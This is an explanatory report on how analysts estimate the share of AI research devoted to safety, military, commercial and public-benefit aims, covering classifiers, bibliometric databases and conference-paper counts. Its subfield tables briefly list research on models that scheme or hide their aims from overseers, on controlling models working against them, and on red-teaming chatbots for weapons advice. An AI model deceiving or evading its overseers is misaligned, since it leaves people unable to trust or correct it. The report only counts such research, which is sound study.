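# Measuring what share of AI research goes to safety, military, commercial and public-benefit purposes

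## What does a share of AI research measure?

People often describe research on artificial intelligence (AI) by how much of it serves each purpose. They may say that a certain percentage is military or concerns safety, or that most of it serves companies and little serves health, education or the relief of poverty. Safety research here means work on keeping AI systems from causing harm through faults, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Analysts estimate these shares by sorting papers, patents, budgets, company disclosures or job advertisements into categories and counting what falls into each. Much of this work belongs to bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, funders and citations.

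Published figures for the same purpose can differ widely. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. Among the papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026, the safety share was 8.3%. Both figures can be correct because they cover different years and different sets of papers, and use different definitions of safety.

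A share of AI research is the amount of research that an analyst counts as serving a purpose, divided by all the AI research that the analyst counts. Changing what counts toward the total changes the share even if no researcher does anything differently. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, in an economic model, that an AI company spends 50% of its computing power on making its models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Safety research is 5% of the company's total computing, but about 9% (5/55) if the total excludes serving customers, which is not research.

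### Four units of effort

The fraction also needs a unit of effort to count. Papers are the usual choice because they are public and databases already list them. Each paper counts as one, whether a student wrote it in a month or a large team spent a year and several million dollars on it. A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work. ETO warns that its totals exclude non-public research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. Military laboratories and companies have the strongest reasons to withhold results, so paper counts tend to understate military and commercial research. They can also miss safety research, since much of it appears only in blog posts and company reports. Patents record some of the commercial work that papers miss, but only inventions that someone thought worth the cost of protecting.

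Money is closer to what most people have in mind when they ask where effort goes, but funding is hard to compare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, found no comprehensive method for comparing AI research funding across countries and agencies. According to the OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* (research and development), analysts have used papers and patents as stand-ins for money, which assumes a direct relationship between funding and output. That assumption is weakest for comparisons between research purposes, which matter most here, because a secret weapons project and an open university project with equal budgets will not produce equal numbers of papers.

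Head counts measure people's time. They leave out equipment, and they are a poor way to classify a researcher who splits their time between safety and products. They also leave out work done by AI, so a team of ten people who direct thousands of AI agents still counts as ten. The AI company Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

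The remaining measure is computing power, or compute. An analyst with access to a company's records could count it in chip-hours, but outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI does so for five large developers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the chips a developer uses from the chips it owns, since some developers mostly rent. Measuring by compute gives the most weight to the work that needs the most compute. When Anthropic released figures on its own use, it said that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so a share of compute does not directly show how much effort safety receives. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported this caveat in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

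AI research also needs both people to come up with ideas and compute to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. By this formula, an imaginary safety team with 10% of a company's staff and 5% of its research compute would have about 7% of the company's combined input. If safety work depends less on compute, with exponents of, say, 0.8 and 0.2, the share is nearer 9%. The formula describes progress in making AI more capable, and nobody knows the right exponents for safety, so the example only shows that "5%" and "10%" can both describe the same team.

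### Four meanings of purpose

After choosing a unit, an analyst sorts the research by purpose. "Purpose" can mean the topic of the work, the aim its authors state, the funder's objective, or the use somebody eventually makes of the result.

Suppose a university team publishes a method for recognising small objects in video from drones. The abstract mentions finding missing people after floods. A defence ministry grant paid for the work.

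An analyst who sorts by topic reads the title and abstract and files the paper under computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. The paper counts as military only if the analyst decided beforehand that spotting objects from the air is a military topic. An analyst who sorts by stated aim would call it public-benefit research, meaning research aimed at health, poverty, education, the environment or similar goals. But authors may choose an example because it appeals to readers, and finding flood victims is more appealing than finding enemy vehicles. Many technical papers state no social aim, so an analyst must guess or leave them out.

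Sorting by the funder's objective puts the paper under defence, provided the authors acknowledged the grant or the ministry published a record of it. Most people care about the paper's eventual use, which nobody can observe on the day of publication. A rescue service might adopt the method, a weapons maker might build it into a targeting system, or both or neither might happen. Patents and products that appear years later give some evidence of use, but with many gaps.

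This paper can therefore be counted as military or not, and both counts are correct. It is also dual use, meaning that it could serve both civilian and military ends. Nearly any advance in recognising objects is dual use, so the share of dual-use papers will be far higher than the share with military funding. A reader who mistakes the first share for the second will badly overestimate how much research armies pay for.

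An analyst also has to decide whether the drone paper can count towards both defence and public benefit. If each document is assigned exactly one purpose (single-label counting), the shares add up to 100%. If a document can have several purposes (multi-label counting), the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Safety research raises the same difficulty. A technique that shows engineers why a model makes mistakes can make the model safer and also help them build a stronger one. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects most research at AI companies to mix safety and capabilities work (*How to pace the US frontier*).

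### How governments classify research

Government statisticians faced this problem long before modern AI and chose to classify research by the funder's objective. European statisticians drew up a classification of research budgets in 1969 and have revised it several times, most recently in 2007, according to Eurostat's *Comparison between NABS 2007 and NABS 1992* (2008). The OECD recommends the same classification in its handbook for research statistics, the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The classification has fourteen "socioeconomic objectives". Health, energy, agriculture, education, the environment and defence each have their own class. Two classes cover the general advancement of knowledge, for research with no more specific objective.

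The manual's example closely resembles the drone paper. A defence ministry funds a project on fuel cells to power equipment in remote, hostile places. The research is about energy, but its primary objective is defence, so the money counts as defence funding. A project can have several objectives, as when a government funds an aircraft mainly for its air force but also hopes for exports and civilian spin-offs. Countries may record all of these objectives domestically, but the OECD asks them to report only the primary one internationally, which is single-label counting.

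It prefers the funder's view partly because researchers are the least likely to know the primary objective behind the money and may see the project quite differently. A budget also records an intention. *Total GBAORD by NABS 2007 socio-economic objectives* (2015), from the European Commission's Knowledge4Policy, describes its figures as budget provisions rather than actual expenditure, and as a sign of how much priority governments give to research.

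The defence class covers research for military purposes and can include basic research that a defence ministry finances, but it excludes civil research that the ministry finances in fields such as weather forecasting, telecommunications and health. If the drone team had used its university's general government grant, statisticians would have counted the money under the general advancement of knowledge, where by convention they put all research funded by such grants, however practical its aim.

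AI fits this scheme badly because it is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every part of the economy. A project that trains a neural network to read X-rays belongs under health, one that trains a similar network to spot crop disease belongs under agriculture, and a study of why such networks learn probably belongs under the advancement of knowledge. The scheme has no class for AI, so an analyst must search every class to find a government's AI research. When the OECD searched thirteen funding streams this way, it counted both projects that develop AI tools and projects that use existing tools to contribute something new to another field. In six of the streams, the most common AI projects dealt with AI techniques or fields such as computer vision. The other streams tended to fund applications, including medical ones.

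Safety and commerce also have no class of their own. "Industrial production and technology" comes closest to commerce, but it describes what a government hopes to improve without specifying who will profit.

### Measuring mistakes in the sorting

Even with agreed definitions, a classifier will put some documents in the wrong category, whether it is a rule, a trained model or a language model that follows written instructions. Four measures describe its errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI papers, experts judge 10 to be about safety.

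| | Experts: safety | Experts: other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: safety | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Classifier: other | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the fraction of the papers labeled as safety that really are safety papers, which is 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the fraction of the real safety papers that the classifier labels as safety, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of the other papers that it wrongly labels as safety, which is 4 of 90, or about 4%.

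A false-positive rate of 4% has little effect on the measured share of a common category, but it can greatly inflate the share of a rare one. If only 2 papers in 100 were about safety and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would label about 6 as safety, tripling the share. Analysts who have measured the error rates can correct for this.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sorters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the classifier and the experts agree on 94 of the 100 papers. The classifier labels 12% of papers as safety and the experts label 10%, so two sorters labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 80.4% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance, 13.6 points, by the maximum possible, 19.6 points, which gives 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A sorter who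 labelled no papers as safety would agree with the experts on 90 of the 100 papers but have a kappa of 0.

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate all compare a classifier's output with experts' labels, which are assumed to be correct. If one team of experts labels a drone paper military because of its grant and another labels it civilian because of its abstract, a better classifier can match one team's labels more closely, but it can't determine which label is right.

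Which error is worse depends on what the figure is for. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition of capabilities work for rules that would slow AI development. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. Doubtful projects therefore count as capabilities, and any safety share a company reported under their definition would be low by design.

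### Who wants the figures

Governments want to know the shares of AI research that go to different purposes so they can check their own policy. In 2019 the OECD's recommendation on AI urged them to consider long-term public investment in research towards trustworthy AI, and a government cannot tell whether it is following that advice without some count of what it funds. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it is publishing its own figures because the world is debating whether to slow AI down and the public needs more information about what happens inside AI companies.

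Some proposals would make a share a legal requirement. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might have to devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research. It doubts that a regulator could tell safety work from capabilities work, so it would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with that compute. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would then have to share the benefits with its rivals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose their use of compute by purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check the disclosures. They concede that capabilities compute is hard to define precisely.

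In the best-known demand, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues 2023, published in *Science* in May 2024) calls on large technology firms and public funding bodies to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research challenges and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list is broad, covering oversight of powerful systems, robustness, bias and defences against misuse, so a narrow count of safety research cannot show whether anyone has met the demand. Chinese and Western scientists made a similar call at a meeting (IDAIS 2023). They asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI R&D on "AI safety", with no mention of ethical use in that figure, and asked governments to fund safety and governance research in at least the same proportion.

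Bengio and colleagues want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, which they describe as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. The two amounts would be comparable only if roughly another third went to something that is neither safety nor capabilities; otherwise capabilities would still get twice as much. To show how far safety lags, they cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern it. This share of papers can't be compared directly with a share of budgets, because a funder whose safety papers made up 2% of its output could be spending well above or well below 2% of its budget on them.

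## Which papers count as AI research in the first place?

The estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety depends on what counts as an AI publication, and no database holds an agreed list. A hospital team that trains a neural network to find tumours may publish in a radiology journal and never write "artificial intelligence". A mathematician's proof about optimisation may appear at a leading AI conference without mentioning machine learning. To count AI publications, analysts search a large collection of papers from many fields and select the AI papers, usually by computer. Most use keyword lists, a database's field labels, or a model trained on papers that researchers have tagged.

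### Keyword lists

The simplest method is to write a list of terms and keep every paper whose title or abstract contains one of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, wrote such a list in 2019, with about 100 terms including "machine learning", "random forest" and "image processing". *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) tested the list on papers from arXiv, an open repository where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Of the papers the list selected, 76% were AI papers (its precision), but it found only 43% of all the AI papers (its recall).

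One reason is that technical abstracts often name a specialised method and nothing more general. Terms also go out of date. Dunham and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The list scored .61 on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily less on older papers. Lists can also miss newer papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) prints a longer list of 104 English terms, which includes neither "transformer" nor "language model". A paper about the technology behind today's chatbots gets in only if its abstract includes another term, such as "deep learning".

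Using a longer list of search terms helps only modestly. The publisher Elsevier gathered 800,000 candidate terms from textbooks, patents, course outlines and news, then cut them to 797. Outside experts could not agree on a set that covered the field and was also specific to AI, so Elsevier's own experts scored the terms and a model learned how to weight them. When Dunham and colleagues adapted this method to arXiv, it reached a precision of .74 and a recall of .49. Using eight times as many terms had raised recall by only six points.

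### Database field labels

Some databases assign every paper to one or more fields, and an analyst can count every paper assigned to "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". CSET uses a scheme that Microsoft developed for its academic database, with 19 broad disciplines and several hundred narrower fields.

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) explains how CSET assigns the labels. A program converts the Wikipedia article on each field, and the sources it cites, into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It does the same with each paper's title and abstract, then calculates how similar the paper's list is to each field's. The three most similar fields become the paper's top fields. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI research if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among them.

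Whether a paper counts as AI research therefore depends on how its machine learning score compares with its scores for other fields. The tumour paper could score well for machine learning and still be excluded because three medical fields score higher.

For its annual AI Index, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs an AI classifier only on papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, labels as computer science. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that this may undercount AI research in other fields, such as the social sciences. Research that applies AI to medicine, farming or teaching often belongs to those fields, so counting only computer science papers probably makes public-benefit research look like a smaller share of AI research than it is.

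### Learning from researchers' own tags

Authors choose subject tags for the papers they post on arXiv, and volunteer editors check the tags. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI research if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, or multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that interact). Of the 1,060,321 papers posted from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 qualified.

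The team then further trained SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, using the titles, abstracts and tags of 80% of the papers. On papers held back for testing, it identified AI research with a precision of .83 and a recall of .85, for an F1 of .84. Among the models for single subjects, F1 was .86 for natural language processing, .84 for computer vision and .75 for robotics, but only .59 for machine learning, where the model missed more than half of the papers.

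Nobody has to maintain a list of terms with this method, because researchers update the definition whenever they tag new work. An analyst who disagrees with the definition can add or remove a tag. Dunham and colleagues left out information retrieval (the study of search) and neural and evolutionary computing. Around 40% of the papers with either as their main subject already had one of the six AI tags, so including the rest would have added about 3,800 papers, or 3.5%.

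The method is limited because arXiv covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. Dunham and colleagues wanted to apply their models to Web of Science, a commercial database with 26.7 million publications from the same decade, but they had no expert labels for it, so they could only check that the results looked plausible, for example that the models selected most articles in AI journals. They also excluded subject categories that had little in common with arXiv, and said they still hoped to cover agriculture and medicine. The classifier is therefore least tested in fields where much public-benefit research appears.

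### Comparing the methods

Schoeberl and colleagues compared these three methods with a fourth, which groups papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. If most papers in a cluster look like AI research, the method counts every paper in it as AI research. They ran all four methods on 1.45 million arXiv papers, 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and CSET's merged collection of 72.6 million publications from all fields. The conference papers and the merged collection date from 2010 or later.

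| Method | AI papers found in the merged collection | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Field labels | 2.72 million | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 2.71 million | 81% | 89% | 87% |

The field labels and the arXiv classifier produced almost the same total, but only 56% of the papers in each set were also in the other. Of the about 5 million papers that at least one of the four methods selected, two or more methods selected 2.6 million, and all four selected only 595,000. The share of papers with a Chinese affiliation also depended on the method, at 35% with citation clusters and 44% with keywords.

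The arXiv classifier performed best, and Schoeberl and colleagues recommend it for English text, with keywords for Chinese. The comparison favoured it, though, because it was trained on arXiv's tags and its training data included many of the conference papers. Some of its apparent mistakes are also debatable, since they depend on how AI research is defined. The conference papers it didn't label as AI include a study of an anonymous online marketplace, presented at a web conference, and a paper on optimisation in networks.

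Nobody has measured the classifier's precision across all fields, where AI is rarer than on arXiv. About 16% of the papers in its arXiv test were AI research, and its scores imply that it wrongly labelled about 2% of the rest as AI. ETO puts AI at 6% of articles in all fields. If the true share were 5% and the error rates were the same as on arXiv, precision would fall to 69% and the count would be about a quarter too high. The real error is probably smaller, because articles in fields like history are easier to rule out than statistics papers.

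### How large is the field?

ETO builds its totals from the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines five sources and holds more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to the corpus's *Documentation*, ETO runs a newer version of the arXiv classifier on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. About half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract, so for those the classifier has little more than a title to use.

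ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. By December 2024, ETO's count for the same years had risen about 12%, to 1,340,744. Records added late probably explain much of the increase, since ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete.

Changes in sources and models also affect the counts. In 2025 ETO stopped using Web of Science, which removed roughly 7% of the publications in the corpus. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the loss as fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on aggregate figures. An even loss can shrink the total without changing any share. The same update included a new model for assigning research fields, which can change the shares by moving papers from one field to another, even if the total stays the same.

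ETO's latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organisation and gives this as 25% of the total, so the total must be about 1.84 million. Part of the rise from 1.2 million comes from revisions rather than growth over time.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a narrower method than ETO, counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, the highest year in its series, while ETO's total averages about 307,000 a year. Stanford's series also has a break, because its data source changed. The 2024 edition used CSET's data and counted more than 240,000 publications in English and Chinese in 2022. The next edition switched to OpenAlex and reported about 243,000 for 2023, up 19.7% from the year before, which implies about 203,000 for 2022. Combining the two editions' headline counts would therefore wrongly show almost no growth from 2022 to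 2023.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) reached a much larger count in *DeepDiveAI*, 4.4 million AI papers from 1956 to 2023, but it is likely to include a great deal of ordinary computer science. They first trained a model to tell papers at three AI conferences from papers in fields such as nursing and agriculture. It was right 98.6% of the time on that easy task, but only 70% of the time on articles from computer science journals and conference proceedings. They then used a language model to label a sample of the first model's results and trained a second model on those labels to produce the final count. On the computer science articles, the second model found 99% of the AI research but also wrongly labelled 63% of the other articles as AI.

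The definition of AI research affects the safety share. ETO's *AI safety* page listed 31,270 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, under a broad definition of safety. That is 2.3% of the 1,340,744 AI articles in the later count. If ETO had defined AI research by citation clusters, and this had made the field 36% smaller, as it did in CSET's comparison, the total would be about 857,000 and the same safety articles would make up 3.6% of it. In practice, some safety articles would drop out too, because ETO counts an article as safety research only if it also counts as AI research.

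### What the counts leave out

Work published only in Chinese is the best-known gap. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) said its figures, from CSET, covered publications in English and Chinese. The 2026 version covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and warns that many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources.

The missing journals may affect the count more than the language rule does. When Schoeberl and colleagues made their comparison, CSET still had access to a major Chinese database, and they searched it with both Chinese and English keywords. Even so, 96% of the AI papers they found had some English text. ETO has since lost access to many Chinese journals, and papers missing from the corpus aren't counted even if they have English abstracts.

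This gap could also distort shares by purpose. In the English-language data for 2019 to 2024, authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 25% of AI articles but only 12% of AI safety articles. If the missing Chinese papers follow the same pattern, including them would lower the worldwide safety share.

Unpublished work is harder to account for. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden military and commercial research exists, or how much including it would change its data. Companies seem to have become more secretive. Industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only 7 of the top 100 of 2023, and Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose fewer details.

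ETO's corpus covers journals, preprint servers such as arXiv, and similar outlets, so it misses public research that appears elsewhere, such as blog posts and company reports. It also misses many workshop papers, unless researchers also post them somewhere that ETO's sources cover. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences, where researchers often present early results.

### Conference papers as the denominator

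An analyst can avoid most of this searching by choosing a few conferences and counting everything they accept. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does this with three leading machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its denominator is the 55,794 papers they accepted for their main programmes from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research.

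This denominator requires no classifier to decide what is AI, and anyone can check the list. But it covers a small and unusual part of the field. All 55,794 papers would make up only about 3% of ETO's total for 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine in those six years, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. Most of them must have appeared outside the three conferences, so a conference count is a poor measure of how much AI research serves health.

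The selection method also changes which countries the papers come from. In CSET's set of 13 leading conferences, 45% of papers had an American affiliation and 25% a Chinese one. Among the AI papers that the arXiv classifier found across all fields, the figures were 14% and 38%.

Each category's share of conference papers also depends on what reviewers like. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. If safety's share of accepted papers rises, researchers may be writing more safety papers, or reviewers may be accepting a larger fraction of them. Classifying the submissions as well as the accepted papers would help tell these apart.

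## What share of AI papers is about safety?

Estimates of safety's share of AI papers range from about 2% to about 12%. The higher figures come from a few leading conferences in recent years, and the highest also uses a broad definition of safety. The lowest, from ETO, uses a broad definition as well, but it covers a much larger and more varied set of articles, most of which have nothing to do with safety or the latest AI models.

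### A broad definition applied to the whole field

ETO found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one with subject experts at CSET. The definition covers research on getting AI systems to do the job they were built for in real-world use, with "minimal adverse side effects". It specifies real-world use because a system can do well on its developers' tests and still fail when it faces unfamiliar conditions or someone trying to trick it.

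ETO counts a wide range of work as safety research, including work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious), explaining a system's decisions, aligning systems with human values, and specifying goals so that a system doesn't pursue the wrong one. It also counts monitoring, testing in real conditions, and training for people who use AI. Work on unwanted bias is included because ETO assumes, without evidence to the contrary, that developers don't intend the bias. For example, it assumes that the makers of a credit-scoring program don't want it to discriminate illegally, so a program that does is failing at its intended function.

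ETO's exclusions are harder to guess. It leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness should mean, but includes methods for building a particular idea of fairness into a system. It also leaves out most work on protecting privacy in machine learning and is less likely to count research on public policy. A study that uses AI to fight crime doesn't count, because the danger doesn't come from AI. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count either, because that harm is too indirect. Safety also has to be a paper's main subject, so a short statement about social impact isn't enough.

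To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. According to ETO's documentation, the staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words or dates, and used them to label a larger set of articles. A classifier trained on those labels then classified every English-language AI article in the corpus.

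ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both times, ETO put safety at 2% of AI research.

By ETO's growth rates, safety's share of AI articles nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, as safety articles increased by 315% and AI articles as a whole by 121%. Averaging over six years obscures this change. Comparing the two six-year periods doesn't reveal it either, because they have five years in common and their percentages are loosely rounded: 30,000 articles out of 1.2 million is 2.5%.

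Safety made up about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024, according to an estimate based on ETO's country counts, as ETO gives no overall percentage. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation and says these are 21% of all safety articles, so the total must be about 56,000, out of roughly 1.84 million AI articles. Some of the rise from 2% may come from changes to ETO's sources. Safety makes up about 4.5% of the AI articles with an American author, 3.9% of those with a German author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author.

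Counting citations instead of articles would give safety more weight. In the 2018 to 2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. A 2% share of articles would then be a 3.5% share of citations.

### Narrower counts at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, defines safety much more narrowly than ETO does. Its team had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sort every accepted paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes. The classes are safety, meaning the alignment and misuse of the most capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covers everything else. Much of what ETO calls safety would fall into the second or third class.

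| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 4.2% share for the whole period is a poor guide to any particular year, because three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. The 2019 figure is based on nine papers, so the team's "25-fold" growth figure would be quite different if a handful of early papers had been classified differently. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is more reliable. The number of safety papers more than tripled that year, while the number of accepted papers grew by about a third. The missing NeurIPS papers probably have little effect on the 2026 share, because the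 three conferences have had similar shares.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) made a second, similar count. They collected 69,290 main-programme papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: the tracker's three conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language technology, and three smaller ones on ethics and society. They classed a paper as safety research if it aimed to understand highly capable systems, align them with human intentions, or prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took that definition from leading AI companies' safety policies and from AI safety research agendas.

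A cheap DeepSeek model first kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, which left 3,172 candidates for safety. A related model with longer instructions then dropped the papers in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182, or 3.1% of all the papers. Safety's share was 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Ethics, a separate class for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

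In each of those four years, Silva and Oduro's safety share is within about 0.3 percentage points of the tracker's, but the two studies have too much in common for this to be strong confirmation. The tracker's three conferences supplied 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. Both teams used nearly the same four classes, and both used DeepSeek models that saw only titles and abstracts. If those models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both counts will be wrong in the same direction. Silva and Oduro reran samples with a Google model but kept the same instructions, so the rerun tests their choice of model but not their definition. The agreement mostly shows that the result holds with a different prompt and a wider set of venues.

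The phrase "highly capable systems" also makes the steep growth harder to interpret. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on defending an image classifier against inputs designed to fool it counts as reliability, while a paper on defending a large language model against such inputs counts as safety. If a research group worked on the first problem in 2020 and moved to the second in 2024, as language models took over the field, its work would enter the safety count even if the group had become no more concerned about safety. Neither study measures how much of the growth comes from such moves.

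A wider definition gives much slower growth. *Brainrot* (2026) counts even deskilling and addiction as AI safety topics. It puts safety at about 9% of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language conferences in 2022, and 12%, or just over 2,000 papers, in 2025. That share rose by a third in three years, while the tracker's rose sixfold. Researchers switching to language models can't explain the whole gap, since the two studies cover different topics and somewhat different conferences. Still, any claim that safety research has exploded should specify the definition of safety used.

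### Safety and ethics in nearly equal numbers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied whether safety researchers and ethics researchers work together, and counted papers as a by-product. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers in the official proceedings. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed these to 11,831. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, and kept 6,442.

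The final labels came from the search terms. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as safety (2,874 papers, or 44.6%), and one that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics (2,959, or 45.9%). The other 609 matched both lists and counted as mixed. This method is blunt. For example, the safety list includes "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validation in its abstract counts as mixed.

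Safety papers make up 2.8% of all 102,329 papers, or 3.4% with the mixed papers. That is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, which is surprising because Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability in general. Their figure is lower than it would otherwise be because their search missed papers that used none of the listed terms, and their collection lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, the year with the highest share. The similarity between the two totals is partly a coincidence, since they count many different papers.

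The definitions part ways over quite ordinary papers:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a chatbot from producing harmful content | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Helping an image classifier cope with fog | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
| Gender bias in a hiring program | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Training on patient records without exposing them | Usually left out | Ethics | Ethics |
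| What fairness ought to mean | Usually left out | Ethics | Ethics |

### What the safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro sorted safety papers into subfields, as did the tracker. The largest subfields are interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming. Few of the papers cover the topics that worry people most about advanced AI. The table omits a few of the smaller subfields.

| Subfield | What researchers do | Tracker, 3 venues, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 10 venues, 2020–2025 |
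|---|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model represents information and reaches its answers | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model on purpose to find its failures | 286 | 422 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model withstand inputs designed to fool it | 298 | 127 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 | 124 |
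| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether a model hides its aims from its overseers | 34 | 14 |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its overseers | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Train a model to misbehave in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
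| Biological risk | Study how AI could help someone cause an outbreak | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers | | 2,328 | 2,182 |

In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The tracker has 101 papers on those four topics, or 4.3%, probably in part because it includes 2026.

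These small numbers are somewhat too low, because the table lists each paper under only one subfield. A paper on examining a model's inner workings to catch it lying may count under interpretability, and one on attacking a chatbot to extract advice on making weapons may count under red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place to publish a test for dangerous capabilities. Even so, many papers would have to be misplaced for scheming or biological risk to be a large part of the total.

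Interpretability is the largest subfield of safety and the most debatable one to include. Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model is a toy that nobody would use. Such research can serve capabilities as well as safety. Excluding the group of papers on interpretability and monitoring would lower safety's share in 2025 from 6.4% to about 4.3%.

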